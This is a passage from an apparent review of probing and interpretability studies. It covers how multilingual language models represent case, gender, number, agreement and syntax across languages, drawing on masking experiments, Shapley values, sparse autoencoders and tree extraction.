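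If a probe trained to separate the vectors of subjects from those of objects in Russian can also separate them in Turkish without retraining, the model probably encodes the distinction in a similar way for both languages. Testing transfer also avoids a weakness of single-language probes, which can succeed by learning particular endings. A probe that had only learned that Finnish words in *-ssa* are in the "in" case would fail on Turkish, where the ending is *-de*.

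Both successful and failed transfer are hard to interpret. Related languages share word pieces, and in most languages subjects usually come before objects, so a probe may transfer because it has learned vocabulary or position. When transfer fails, the model may represent the feature differently in the two languages, or the annotators may have used one label for two different things.

Two languages could also have the same layout but occupy different regions of the model's vector space. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found signs of this in mBERT. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence in 5,000 English-German translation pairs and computed the mean difference between the English and German vectors. When they added that difference to an English vector, its nearest neighbour was the correct German translation more than half the time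 in all but the lowest layers. A boundary that works for English could therefore fail for German just because the German vectors are shifted.

### Transfer and word order

In their main experiments, Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it in another, using 41 languages from Universal Dependencies. Fine-tuning changed weights throughout the model, so the results show how well mBERT transfers a newly learned skill across languages, which is not quite the same as showing what its hidden states contained before fine-tuning.

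After training on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, the model tagged 91.1 percent of Hindi words correctly, although Hindi uses the Devanagari script and the two languages share almost no word pieces. After training on English, it scored 87.1 percent on Bulgarian but only 49.4 percent on Japanese. English and Bulgarian usually have subject-verb-object order (SVO), while Japanese puts the verb last (SOV). To test whether word order explained the gap, the researchers averaged accuracy over all pairs of different languages, grouped by word order.

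| Trained on | Tested on SVO languages | Tested on SOV languages |
|---|---|---|
| SVO languages | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| SOV languages | 64.0 | 64.2 |

Pires and colleagues concluded that transfer works best between languages that share word order. The top row fits that conclusion, but in the bottom row, models trained on verb-final (SOV) languages did no better on other SOV languages than on SVO ones. The SVO group is mostly European, with many close relatives, while the SOV group includes Basque, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. Family relationship could therefore explain the high score in the top left just as well as word order does. The grouping also puts Russian and Finnish with English because SVO is their most common order, so it provides little evidence about flexible word order.

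### Syntax trees in eleven languages

Part-of-speech tags describe single words. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, tested whole syntax trees with the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning had introduced a year earlier for English. In the tree for *Masha lyubit Vanyu*, each name is one link away from the verb and two links away from the other name. The probe is a matrix B that maps hidden states into a space where squared distance should match the number of links:

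d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²

Training adjusts B to minimise the gap between this distance and the true tree distance across all word pairs in the training sentences. To recover the tree of a new sentence, the researchers compute the distance between every pair of words, then connect all the words with the set of links whose total distance is smallest. They score the result by UUAS, the share of links in the reference tree that the method recovers.

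They trained probes on mBERT's hidden states in eleven languages and compared them with two baselines. One links each word to its neighbour. The other applies the same kind of probe to a version of mBERT with trained embeddings but random layers above them. The table gives UUAS in percent for some of the languages.

| Test language | Better baseline | Probe trained on the same language | Probe trained on the other ten |
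|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.7 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Czech | 57.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 |
| Finnish | 54.9 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 54.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

Probes transferred to inflected languages no worse than to others. A probe trained without Latvian trees achieved 86 percent of the gain over the baseline that a probe trained on them did. The figure was 74 percent for Finnish, 51 percent for English and 32 percent for Chinese.

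Chi and colleagues also tested whether the shared space depends on the order of noun and adjective, using French, which has both orders. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first recovered 84 percent of French noun-adjective links with the adjective first and 86 percent of those with the noun first, so the order in the training languages hardly mattered. But most adjectives are close to their noun in either order, so a probe that favoured nearby words would also do well on this test.

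Position does affect the results of another of their analyses. They represented each link by the difference between the transformed vectors of its two words and plotted these differences in two dimensions. English and French links of the same type mostly fell into the same clusters, although the probe had not been trained on link types. But adjuncts, phrases such as "in the morning", clustered with subjects when they were near the start of the sentence and with objects otherwise. If early position makes a phrase look like a subject, a Russian object at the front of its clause might look like one too.

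The plots are qualitative evidence, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out shared word pieces as a cause of transfer for every pair of languages. They also do not claim that mBERT uses this space to predict words.

### Subjects, objects and ergative case

In *The lawyer laughed*, the verb is intransitive: it has no object. Most European languages are nominative-accusative, which means they give this subject the same case as the subject of a transitive verb, as in *The lawyer chased the dog*. Basque has an ergative system, in which the subject of "laughed" has the same case as the object of "chased", and only the transitive subject takes the ergative ending. Hindi and Urdu follow the ergative pattern only in some constructions.

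In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) used this difference to test whether mBERT's hidden states reflect the grammar of a language beyond what any one sentence shows. For each of 24 languages, they trained a small network to distinguish 1,012 transitive subjects from 1,012 objects. They then applied it to intransitive subjects, which were not in its training data. Its classifications indicate whether mBERT's vectors for these nouns are closer to those of transitive subjects or objects.

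The classifiers learned the original distinction well, with accuracy above 90 percent for most languages in layers 7 to 10. They mostly classified intransitive subjects as subjects, but did so least often in Basque, Hindi and Urdu, where the results showed only a tendency towards ergativity.

A Basque classifier could get this result from spelling alone, because the ergative ending *-k* appears on transitive subjects but not on intransitive subjects or objects. Tests on other languages help to rule this out, because a classifier can't use Basque endings to label Spanish or Russian nouns. In those tests, classifiers trained on the three ergative or partly ergative languages were also more likely to label intransitive subjects as objects.

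Word order may still contribute. Basque, Hindi and Urdu usually put the verb last. In a verb-final transitive clause, the noun just before the verb is typically the object, but in an intransitive clause it is the subject. A classifier that relied on closeness to the verb would therefore tend to treat intransitive subjects as objects. Comparing these languages with verb-final ones that have nominative case would help separate the two explanations. For Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, the classifier also leaned somewhat towards treating intransitive subjects as objects. One possible reason is that Finnish subjects in sentences like "there is milk" often take the partitive, a case common on objects.

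When Papadimitriou and colleagues applied each classifier to transitive subjects and objects in the other 23 languages, it averaged 82.6 percent accuracy in layer 10, and some pairs of languages exceeded 90 percent. But the classifiers did not rely on grammatical role alone. They did not clearly classify the subjects of passive sentences, such as *the lawyer* in *The lawyer was chased by a cat*, as either subjects or objects. Being animate also raised a noun's probability of being classified as a transitive subject by about 16 percent, even after the researchers controlled for its actual role. People and animals tend to act on things in every language, so part of the accuracy across languages may come from knowledge of the world.

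### When one label covers different things

Universal Dependencies uses the same relation, subject, for ergative and absolutive nouns in Basque and for nominative nouns in Russian. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore had to separate transitive from intransitive subjects, and they counted a subject as transitive if its verb also had an object in the sentence. This rule misclassifies a transitive subject as intransitive when the speaker leaves out an object that is clear from context, as some languages allow.

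Case labels are harder still to compare. The Turkish dative marks both recipients ("to Masha") and destinations (*eve*, "to the house"). Russian uses its dative for recipients but expresses "into the house" with a preposition and the accusative. Finnish has no dative and marks recipients with a case whose basic meaning is "onto". The nominative differs too, because Turkish puts definite objects in the accusative (*kitabı okudum*, "I read the book") but often leaves indefinite ones in the bare form that annotators label nominative (*kitap okudum*, "I read a book"). A probe trained on Russian nominatives could identify subjects perfectly and still miss these objects.

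*A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that labels affect transfer. The researchers trained linear probes on mBERT's hidden states in Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. Each probe predicted all of a word's parts of speech and grammatical features at once. They scored each label by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

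For nominative case, Shapiro and colleagues' separate probes of mBERT for each language scored 0.96 in Spanish and 0.79 in Turkish. A single probe trained on six of the languages together scored only 0.14 in Spanish and 0.65 in Turkish. They point out that only pronouns carry the nominative label in the Spanish treebank, whereas nouns, adjectives and even verbs can carry it in the Turkish one. A probe that followed the Turkish pattern would label many Spanish nouns nominative, and each would count as an error. Shapiro and colleagues infer that mBERT does not represent the nominative as one notion across languages, but the mismatch between the treebanks could lower the shared probe's score even if mBERT did.

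They also tested the probes on Arabic, Chinese, Marathi, Slovenian, Tagalog and Yoruba, six languages that mBERT was trained on but the probes were not. Nouns transferred relatively well and verbs slightly less well. Adjectives transferred poorly to Chinese and worse to Tagalog and Yoruba. The researchers suggest that mBERT may not have been trained on enough text in the smaller languages to connect their adjectives with those in other languages. Languages also differ in what counts as an adjective. In Chinese, words for properties can serve as predicates without a verb like "to be", much as verbs do, so whether they are labelled adjectives or verbs depends partly on the annotation scheme. The Tagalog test set also has only 55 sentences.

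Some successes have simple explanations. The Croatian probe scored 0.95 on conditional mood in Slovenian, largely because both languages mark it with the same word, *bi*. Transfer from Hebrew to Arabic cannot depend on shared spelling, because the scripts differ. The Hebrew probe did better on Arabic than any other single-language probe, but its overall F1 was only 0.56.

### Whether the same neurons carry a feature

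A different approach is to train a probe for each language and compare which parts of the hidden state the probes use. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues did this for 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages in *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022). A neuron here is one of the numbers in the hidden state, which has 768 of them in mBERT. For each category and language, they found the 50 neurons in the last layer that were most useful to a linear probe, then counted how many of these each pair of languages shared. They split the data so that words with the same dictionary form never appeared in both the training and test sets.

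On average, about 20 percent of the top neurons overlapped between two languages, compared with the roughly 6.5 percent expected for two random sets of 50. The next table gives the percentage of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant.

| Feature | Pairs compared | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
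| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Number is the most widely shared of these features, and case is shared much less. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap is generally lower for categories with more values, and higher between related languages and for languages with more training text. The low overlap for case could reflect differences between the probes' tasks rather than separate representations for each language. A German probe distinguishes four cases, while a Finnish probe must also distinguish "in" from "out of" and "onto". The most useful neurons for each probe could therefore differ even if the model represented the nominative identically in both languages. Comparing the same pair of cases across languages, where such a pair exists, would be a fairer test.

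### Changing a neuron and watching the prediction

An intervention tests whether the model uses a feature, which a probe cannot show. Researchers change something inside the model while it processes a sentence and measure the effect on its predictions.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, intervened on subject-verb agreement. Take the prompt *The doctor near the cars ___ it*. They first computed how much the model preferred the wrong verb form:

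y = P(*observe*) / P(*observes*)

This ratio should be below 1. Next they ran the model on *The doctors near the cars ___ it* and recorded the value of one neuron. They returned to the original prompt, set that neuron to the recorded value, left the other neurons unchanged, and computed the ratio again. The neuron's indirect effect is the average relative change over many prompts:

indirect effect = average of (y after the change − y before) / y before

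If the neuron helps the model choose the verb form, setting it to its value for a plural subject should make *observe* more likely, which counts as a positive effect. The effect would be near zero for a neuron that the model did not use for agreement, even if a probe could read number from it perfectly.

The researchers translated the English sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested mBERT, several single-language models and XGLM, a multilingual generative model with 564 million parameters. For each multilingual model, they found the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each language and compared these sets across languages. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was significant for every construction tested, but much smaller than the overlap between constructions within one language. In mBERT, languages rarely shared agreement neurons.

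This seems to conflict with the finding that number neurons in mBERT overlap significantly for 40 percent of language pairs, but the two studies measured different things. Stańczak and colleagues looked in the last layer for neurons that encode number on any word, whereas Mueller and colleagues looked in all layers for neurons that change the form of a verb. A model could represent plurality the same way across languages and still use partly separate mechanisms to choose verb endings in each language.

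Mueller and colleagues also found that mBERT's preference for the right verb form barely shifted when they changed the subject, although altering only the model's most influential neurons had a very large effect. They attribute this to many other neurons that each push weakly in the wrong direction. A test of output alone could therefore underestimate how much agreement information the model contains.

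The method is seriously limited for inflected languages because it requires each subject and verb to be a single token. XLM-R splits so many of the nouns and verbs that the researchers excluded it. Most long inflected forms in a language like Turkish would also be split into several tokens.

A stronger test is to find a direction in the model's internal values using one language, then use it to change the model's behaviour in another. Graichen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment of this kind by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on the generative model Gemma 2B. Shifting the model's internal values for Spanish sentences in a direction taken from English sentences switched the verb it predicted between singular and plural. This is good evidence that the model uses a shared mechanism for English and Spanish, but neither language marks case on nouns and both usually use subject-verb-object order.

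### Shared features in generative models

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so changing one can have side effects. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this problem. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state x as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current token, which is zero for most features. Researchers can strengthen or remove one feature without changing the others.

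In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of two generative models. Llama 3 8B was trained on text that was over 90 percent English, while Aya 23 8B was built for 23 languages. They then trained probes for grammatical concepts in those 23 languages and identified the 32 autoencoder features that most affected each probe. Up to half of these features were shared across languages, with similar sharing in both models. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

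In Llama 3, removing the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61 percent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 percent. These results show which features the probes relied on, but not whether the model needs them to produce correct sentences.

To test output, the researchers had Llama 3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a very high or low value, aiming, for example, to get a past-tense translation of a present-tense sentence. Changing one feature was often enough to change tense, number or gender, and other grammatical properties usually stayed the same. This is much better evidence that the model uses shared features. However, the researchers chose the features by hand and had to tune their strength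 for particular languages and concepts, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the probes had little effect on what the model wrote.

Brinkmann and colleagues did not steer case, where labels are hardest to match. They note that grammatical concepts do not correspond one to one across languages, since Finnish has far more cases than German, and related languages can assign different genders to the same noun. The features they found also reflect fusional inflection to some extent. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 percent of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9 percent across pairs of grammatical values. The researchers connect this overlap with words that mark both at once, such as French *il* ("he").

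*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared many more languages. It identified the 1 percent of a model's units (single numbers in its hidden states) that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In English, switching off these units lowered accuracy on minimal pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven generative models, compared with 1.7 points for random units. In the multilingual model Gemma 3 4B, English shared about 10 percent of its agreement units with Russian and 2.2 percent with Chinese, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance.

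Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared units for subject-verb number agreement in Gemma across 90 languages. Overlap ranged from none for Tamil and Breton to 72 percent for Czech and Serbo-Croatian. In the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. But languages with similar syntax are often related and share vocabulary and endings, as Czech and Serbo-Croatian do. They did not switch off units found in one language to see whether agreement failed in another, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

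Writing systems may account for some of the differences between languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of sparse features. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by studying both neurons and sparse features. Pires and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem in mBERT. After training on ordinary Hindi and English, it tagged mixed Hindi-English text with 86.6 percent accuracy when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but 50.4 percent when it was in Latin letters. Script cannot fully explain shared agreement units, since those for English and Russian overlap well above chance despite the languages' different alphabets.

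Researchers are still working out how to interpret sparse features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formal theory of causation to define what these features mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against extending current results to all morphologically diverse languages. It recommends keeping the meaning of test sentences constant where possible, using minimal grammatical contrasts, and checking whether the same intervention has the predicted effect in each language. To test case, researchers could use Russian, Turkish and Finnish sentences with the same content and change only whether a noun is a recipient, regardless of which case label the treebanks give the ending.

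## Which words in a sentence carry the grammatical information

A case probe for Finnish can rely on the noun's ending, but one for German needs the article. In the second half of their study, Acs and colleagues tested which words their 247 probes depended on by removing or reordering parts of the sentences and measuring how far accuracy fell.

### Masking and shuffling

They altered the sentences in five ways. In the example below, the target is *read* and the probe has to name its tense.

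| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Yesterday she opened the letter and **read** it to him |
| Mask the target | Yesterday she opened the letter and ___ it to him |
| Mask two words before | Yesterday she opened the ___ ___ **read** it to him |
| Mask two words after | Yesterday she opened the letter and **read** ___ ___ him |
| Mask two words on each side | Yesterday she opened the ___ ___ **read** ___ ___ him |
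| Shuffle | letter him opened **read** the to yesterday it and she |

The blank is the mask token used in the models' training. One mask replaces the whole target, however many subword pieces it has, so the probe cannot use the word's length. Shuffling does not remove any words, so the target keeps its spelling.

The language model stays frozen throughout. Ács (2025), in *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*, a dissertation that covers the same experiments, explains that the probe was retrained on the altered sentences for each change. A retrained probe can use whatever clues are left, so a drop in accuracy means it found no full replacement for what was removed. The removed words may still have been informative even if accuracy holds, because other words may have supplied the same information.

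The researchers express each loss as a share of the original accuracy:

E = 1 − Acc(perturbed) / Acc(original)

A negative value means that the change helped the probe. The table gives averages over all 247 tasks, in percent.

| Change | mBERT accuracy | mBERT effect | XLM-R accuracy | XLM-R effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | – | 91.8 | – |
| Target masked | 75.8 | 16.2 | 80.0 | 12.7 |
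| Shuffled | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.1 | 6.4 |
| Two words before masked | 88.4 | 2.3 | 90.3 | 1.6 |
| Two words after masked | 89.1 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Two words on each side masked | 86.0 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 4.4 |

The target word matters most. Even without it, the probes are right 76 or 80 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for always guessing the most common answer, so the rest of the sentence is often enough to identify the feature. The words before and after the target also provide partly overlapping information. For mBERT, masking both sides lowers accuracy by 5.0 percent, more than the 3.8 percent total from masking each side separately.

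Shuffling seems to lower accuracy mainly by separating the target from its neighbours. Across the tasks, its effect correlates with the effect of masking two words on each side of the target (0.96 for mBERT and 0.95 for XLM-R). This limits what the test can show about languages with flexible word order. A Russian speaker can place *v dome* ("in the house") almost anywhere in a clause, but the preposition must come before its noun. Random shuffling breaks up such phrases, so a loss of accuracy in Russian does not show that the model relies on the order of subject, verb and object.

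The effect measure can mislead in comparisons between features. A probe with two possible answers can be right at least half the time by guessing, so it can lose at most about half its accuracy. The Hungarian case probe, with 18 possible answers, can lose far more. Part of any difference between grammatical number and case may therefore come from how many answers each probe has to choose from.

### Features and families

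Verb probes rely almost entirely on the verb's own form, and shuffling the sentence barely affects them. Case probes lose accuracy when the target word is hidden or the sentence is shuffled. Neither change has much effect on probes for the gender and number of adjectives. Acs and colleagues point out that adjectives copy these features from their nouns, so either word can supply the information.

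*Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how grammatical gender changed between Latin and Occitan, a Romance language of southern France, found similar redundancy. An mBERT-based classifier scored 0.929 on gender (F1 averaged over the genders) with the noun and its context, and 0.902 with the noun masked. A version given only the noun scored 0.665. The paper concludes that the noun's form carries most of the gender signal, but masking the noun lowered the score so little that the context must contain nearly all of that signal as well.

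Accuracy drops most for proper nouns when the neighbouring words are masked. Acs and colleagues suggest this is because Slavic names are often indeclinable. Many foreign names are indeclinable, but ordinary Russian names such as *Masha* do inflect. Multiword names may also contribute, since the case ending may be on a different word from the target.

Of the language families, Uralic (here Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian) and Indic (Hindi and Urdu) differ most. Masking the target word reduces the accuracy of Uralic probes by over 20 percent, but shuffling the words hardly affects it. Indic probes lose little accuracy when the target is masked, and shuffling lowers their accuracy more than in any other family. For case, masking the two words after the target reduces the accuracy of Indic probes by over 20 percent, while masking the two before it has almost no effect. Germanic, Semitic and Slavic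 case probes lose a moderate amount of accuracy when the two preceding words are masked, and improve slightly when the two following words are masked. These are averages over varied tasks, and the standard deviation within a family is often larger than the average effect.

The researchers also grouped the languages automatically by their perturbation effects. Most language families stayed together. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian also grouped with Basque and Turkish, which are unrelated to them but also agglutinative. German rarely grouped with any other language. The grouping of the agglutinative languages is weaker evidence of similarity because none of them has grammatical gender. The researchers replaced missing values with the average over the other languages, so these five received identical numbers for every gender task, which made them more similar regardless of their other results.

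### Dividing the credit between positions

Masking one part of a sentence at a time underestimates the importance of clues that duplicate each other, so Acs and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are nine parts of the sentence: the target, each of the three words on either side of it, everything further to the left, and everything further to the right.

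The method needs a value for every set S of visible positions. With all other positions masked, that value is:

v(S) = 100 × (Acc(S) − Acc(nothing visible)) / (Acc(everything visible) − Acc(nothing visible))

It is 0 when the whole sentence is masked and 100 when none of it is, which also removes the problem with guessing. The published formula counts masked positions instead of visible ones, but it leads to the same shares. The Shapley value of position i is then

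φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is the number of positions, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In other words, one works out how much position i adds to each possible set of other positions, averages these gains for each set size, and then averages over the sizes.

Suppose a German case probe receives only an article and a noun, as in *des Mannes* ("of the man"), where both words mark the genitive. Suppose also that its accuracy is 40 percent with both words masked, 80 percent with only the article visible, 60 percent with only the noun visible, and 90 percent with both visible. On the scale above, the article alone scores 80, the noun alone 40, and the two together 100.

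- The noun adds 40 by itself and 20 once the article is visible, so its Shapley value is 30.
- The article adds 80 by itself and 60 once the noun is visible, so its Shapley value is 70.

The shares add up to 100. Masking only one word at a time would give losses of 20 and 60, which leaves out the 20 points that either word can supply. Shapley values split those points equally between the two words.

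Nine positions give 2⁹ = 512 sets, and each set requires a separate probe for every task and model. In the whole study, the researchers trained about 460,000 probes, which took roughly 38 days on a single graphics processor. They averaged the main results over ten runs but ran each Shapley experiment only once, so small differences between shares may be noise.

The next table gives the average shares in percent. The character LSTM is the network that reads letters and has no pre-training.

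| Model | Words before | Target | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 24.3 | 58.9 | 16.7 |
| XLM-R | 27.0 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Character LSTM | 15.7 | 79.0 | 5.3 |

The target word receives more than half the credit, and nearby words receive most of the rest. Words four or more positions away on either side together receive only about 11 percent in mBERT and XLM-R. The target is the most important position in 219 of the 247 tasks. The word just before it is the most important in 16 tasks, the word just after it in 11, and the second word after it in one.

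### Hindi postpositions and German articles

That last task concerns case in Hindi adjectives. Hindi puts words like "to" and "in" after the noun, so they are called postpositions. A noun followed by a postposition takes the oblique case. "Good boy" is *accha larka*, and "to the good boy" is *acche larke ko*, with the postposition *ko*. Without *ko*, *acche larke* is the nominative plural, "good boys". Many other nouns do not change in the singular, such as *ghar* ("house") in *ghar mein* ("in the house"). The reliable clue to case is therefore the postposition, which comes one word after a noun and two words after an adjective.

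The Shapley values match this closely. Acs and colleagues give somewhat different figures in two passages, but in both, the next word gets between 64 and 73 percent of the credit for the case of Hindi and Urdu nouns and names. For Hindi adjectives, the second word after the target gets 59 percent in one passage and 82 percent in the other. When the researchers first report that masking the words after an Indic noun has a large effect, they suspect that complex word order overwhelms the models. The postpositions explain the effect better, which suggests that the models have learned a regular pattern of Hindi grammar.

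For grammatical case in Hindi names, the target's own share is −12 percent, so on average the probe does better without seeing the name. A small probe trained on 2,000 sentences can pick up accidental associations between particular names and cases, which then cause errors on the new names in the test set. Hiding a word could never help a perfect classifier, because extra information is at worst useless to it. Shapley values measure how useful a position is to this kind of probe, which is related to, but not the same as, how much information the position contains.

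In German, the word before a noun, typically its article, carries more information about the noun's case than the noun itself. Only four of the ten German tasks depend mainly on the target word. The next word, usually the noun, carries the most information about a German adjective's gender and number, because an ending like the *-en* in *kleinen* ("small") fits every gender and both numbers. The gender of Czech adjectives also depends on the next word. The preceding word matters most for the case of Arabic and Irish nouns. The researchers connect this with verb-first word order, and add that a preceding verb or preposition partly determines Arabic case.

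These results depend on where the writing system puts spaces. Finnish *talossa* and Hindi *ghar mein* both mean "in the house", but the Finnish marker is part of the noun and the Hindi one is a separate word. Masking the target therefore removes the marker in Finnish but not in Hindi. If Finnish put a space before *-ssa*, its results would probably be much closer to the Hindi ones, even if the model had learned the same grammar.

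### Why the words before count for more

Acs and colleagues found that in both mBERT and XLM-R, the words before the target get about 45 percent more credit than the words after it. The preceding words get more credit in 172 of the 247 tasks. Nothing in the design of these models favours one direction, and versions with random weights don't show this difference. The researchers conclude that the asymmetry comes from language itself, and that grammatical features tend to spread forward through a sentence.

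The choice of languages may be enough to explain the asymmetry. Of the 247 tasks, 212 are in Indo-European languages, most of them European. In these languages, articles and prepositions usually come before the noun, and subjects usually come before the verb. Hindi and Urdu, which have postpositions, show the opposite pattern for case. Japanese and Korean also mark case after the noun, but the study excluded Japanese because its treebanks lack the morphological annotation, and Korean because its largest treebanks use different labels. The researchers accept that a more balanced sample might not show the asymmetry.

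One of them, Hamerlik (2024), still listed the asymmetry as unexplained in a later seminar talk, *Indirect Probing Experiments*. The talk also presented a more targeted version of the masking tests, which chooses words by their grammatical relation to the target. Masking a target together with its subject lowered accuracy by about 10 percent compared with masking the target alone. Masking it together with an adjective that modifies it lowered accuracy by about 6 percent. These drops are expected if the probes use agreement. But subjects and adjectives also tend to be close to the words they agree with, so masking unrelated words at the same distance would be a useful control.

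### Languages, models or probes

The two models respond to the changes in very similar ways. Ács and colleagues report that, across tasks, the effects on the two models correlate at 0.83 for masking the two words before the target, 0.85 for the two words after, 0.91 for both sides, 0.93 for the target and 0.96 for shuffling. They take this as a sign that the tests reveal more about the languages than about the models.

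The outliers support these results, since most have a simple grammatical explanation that would hold for any competent reader of the language. The character LSTM also shows the same broad trends, although it shares neither architecture nor pre-training with mBERT and XLM-R. But those two models have the same basic design and training task, so their agreement is weak evidence about models in general. In the LSTM, the target gets 79 percent of the credit, presumably because 2,000 sentences are enough to learn many endings but not how the surrounding words affect them. How much the context contributes therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the language.

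Ács also prompted GPT-4o, a generative model from 2024, to name the features in the same 247 tasks. Its average accuracy fell between those of mBERT and XLM-R, but the tasks it did well on were often different. Its scores across tasks correlated at only 0.55 with those of either model, compared with 0.95 between the two. GPT-4o did better than they did on gender and worse on case, and it fell furthest behind in Hindi, Urdu, Finnish and Basque. Even the character LSTM far outperformed it on case in agglutinative languages. This gap may partly reflect how well GPT-4o handles linguistic terms, because prompting requires a model to name the case and probing does not.

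Probing results like these do not show which words the model uses to predict text, and retraining the probe widens the gap between what the probe can detect and what the model uses. Probes retrained on shuffled sentences keep over 93 percent of their original accuracy. But when Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) shuffled sentences without retraining anything, in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, the same two models almost never predicted a hidden word correctly.

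### Features generalise better than languages

Acs and colleagues also asked whether tasks in the same language resemble one another. Each task had nine Shapley values, one per position. They averaged these values over all tasks in a language, such as Polish, and measured how far each task was from that average. They did the same for tasks that share a feature, such as case, and for tasks that share a part of speech. The average distance was 0.37 by language, 0.25 by feature and 0.26 by part of speech.

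The grammatical feature a task tests, such as case, is a better guide to where the useful words are than the task's language, such as Polish. If anything, the comparison is probably biased towards languages, because there are 42 of them and only four features, and members of smaller groups tend to be closer to their group's average. The researchers conclude that languages are rarely the right unit for general claims, including claims that one model is better than another at a particular language.

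Average probe accuracy, which is a separate measure from the distances to the clues, is misleading when languages are compared because it depends on which features each language has. Ács lists Irish, Latin, Icelandic, Albanian and German as the languages with the lowest average scores, and Turkish, French, Armenian, English and Catalan as those with the highest, with wide variation between tasks in the same language. English has only two tasks, noun number and verb tense, while German has case and gender tasks for nouns, names and adjectives. Armenian has a single task, and Turkish has no gender. Saying that "the model is worse at German than at English" therefore compares results on different tasks, and a fair comparison would have to start with the features that both languages mark.

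## Syntax trees and hidden states of corrupted sentences

Acs and colleagues retrained a probe for every change they made to their sentences, so their results partly reflect what each probe could learn from the altered text. In *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova avoided training a probe. They altered sentences in English, Swedish and Russian, extracted a syntax tree from the model before and after each change, and measured how much worse the second tree was.

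English, Russian and Swedish all usually have subject-verb-object order. Russian also accepts the other five orders, while the researchers count only one other in English, object-subject-verb (as in "This book I like"). In a Swedish main clause, the verb has to come second.

### Three degrees of corruption

The researchers made three kinds of change, with 10,000 pairs of original and altered sentences for each kind in each language.

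| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase swap | He did not go to school yesterday | He did not go school to yesterday |
| Clause rotation | He manages to tell her that she has been resurrected | That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her |
| Full shuffle | She wanted to go to London | Wanted London go she to to |

The words moved in a phrase swap always form a phrase, and clause rotation keeps each branch of the syntax tree intact as the branch moves around the main verb. The rotation sentences average about 20 tokens and those in the other tasks 10 to 13, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

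The two models were mBERT and the encoder of mBART, which covers 25 languages and learned to reconstruct damaged text.

### Extracting a tree without a probe

The first method uses attention. Each attention head in a Transformer computes how much every word draws on every other word. mBERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which gives 144 tables of weights per sentence. An algorithm then finds the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words without forming a loop and has the largest total weight. Suppose we ignore direction, and a head gives the link between *Masha* and *lyubit* a weight of 0.6, the link between *lyubit* and *Vanyu* 0.5, and the link between the two names 0.2. A tree over three words has two links, and the best pair adds up to 1.1. This tree correctly attaches both names to the verb.

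The second method, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, developed for English BERT, replaces attention weights with the effect of one word on the prediction of another. To find the effect of *Masha* on *lyubit*, one masks *lyubit* and records the model's vector at the gap, then masks *Masha* as well and records the vector again:

impact(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(i masked) − hᵢ(i and j masked)‖

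The larger the distance, the more word j mattered for predicting word i. Measuring this distance for every pair of words gives a table from which one can extract a tree as before.

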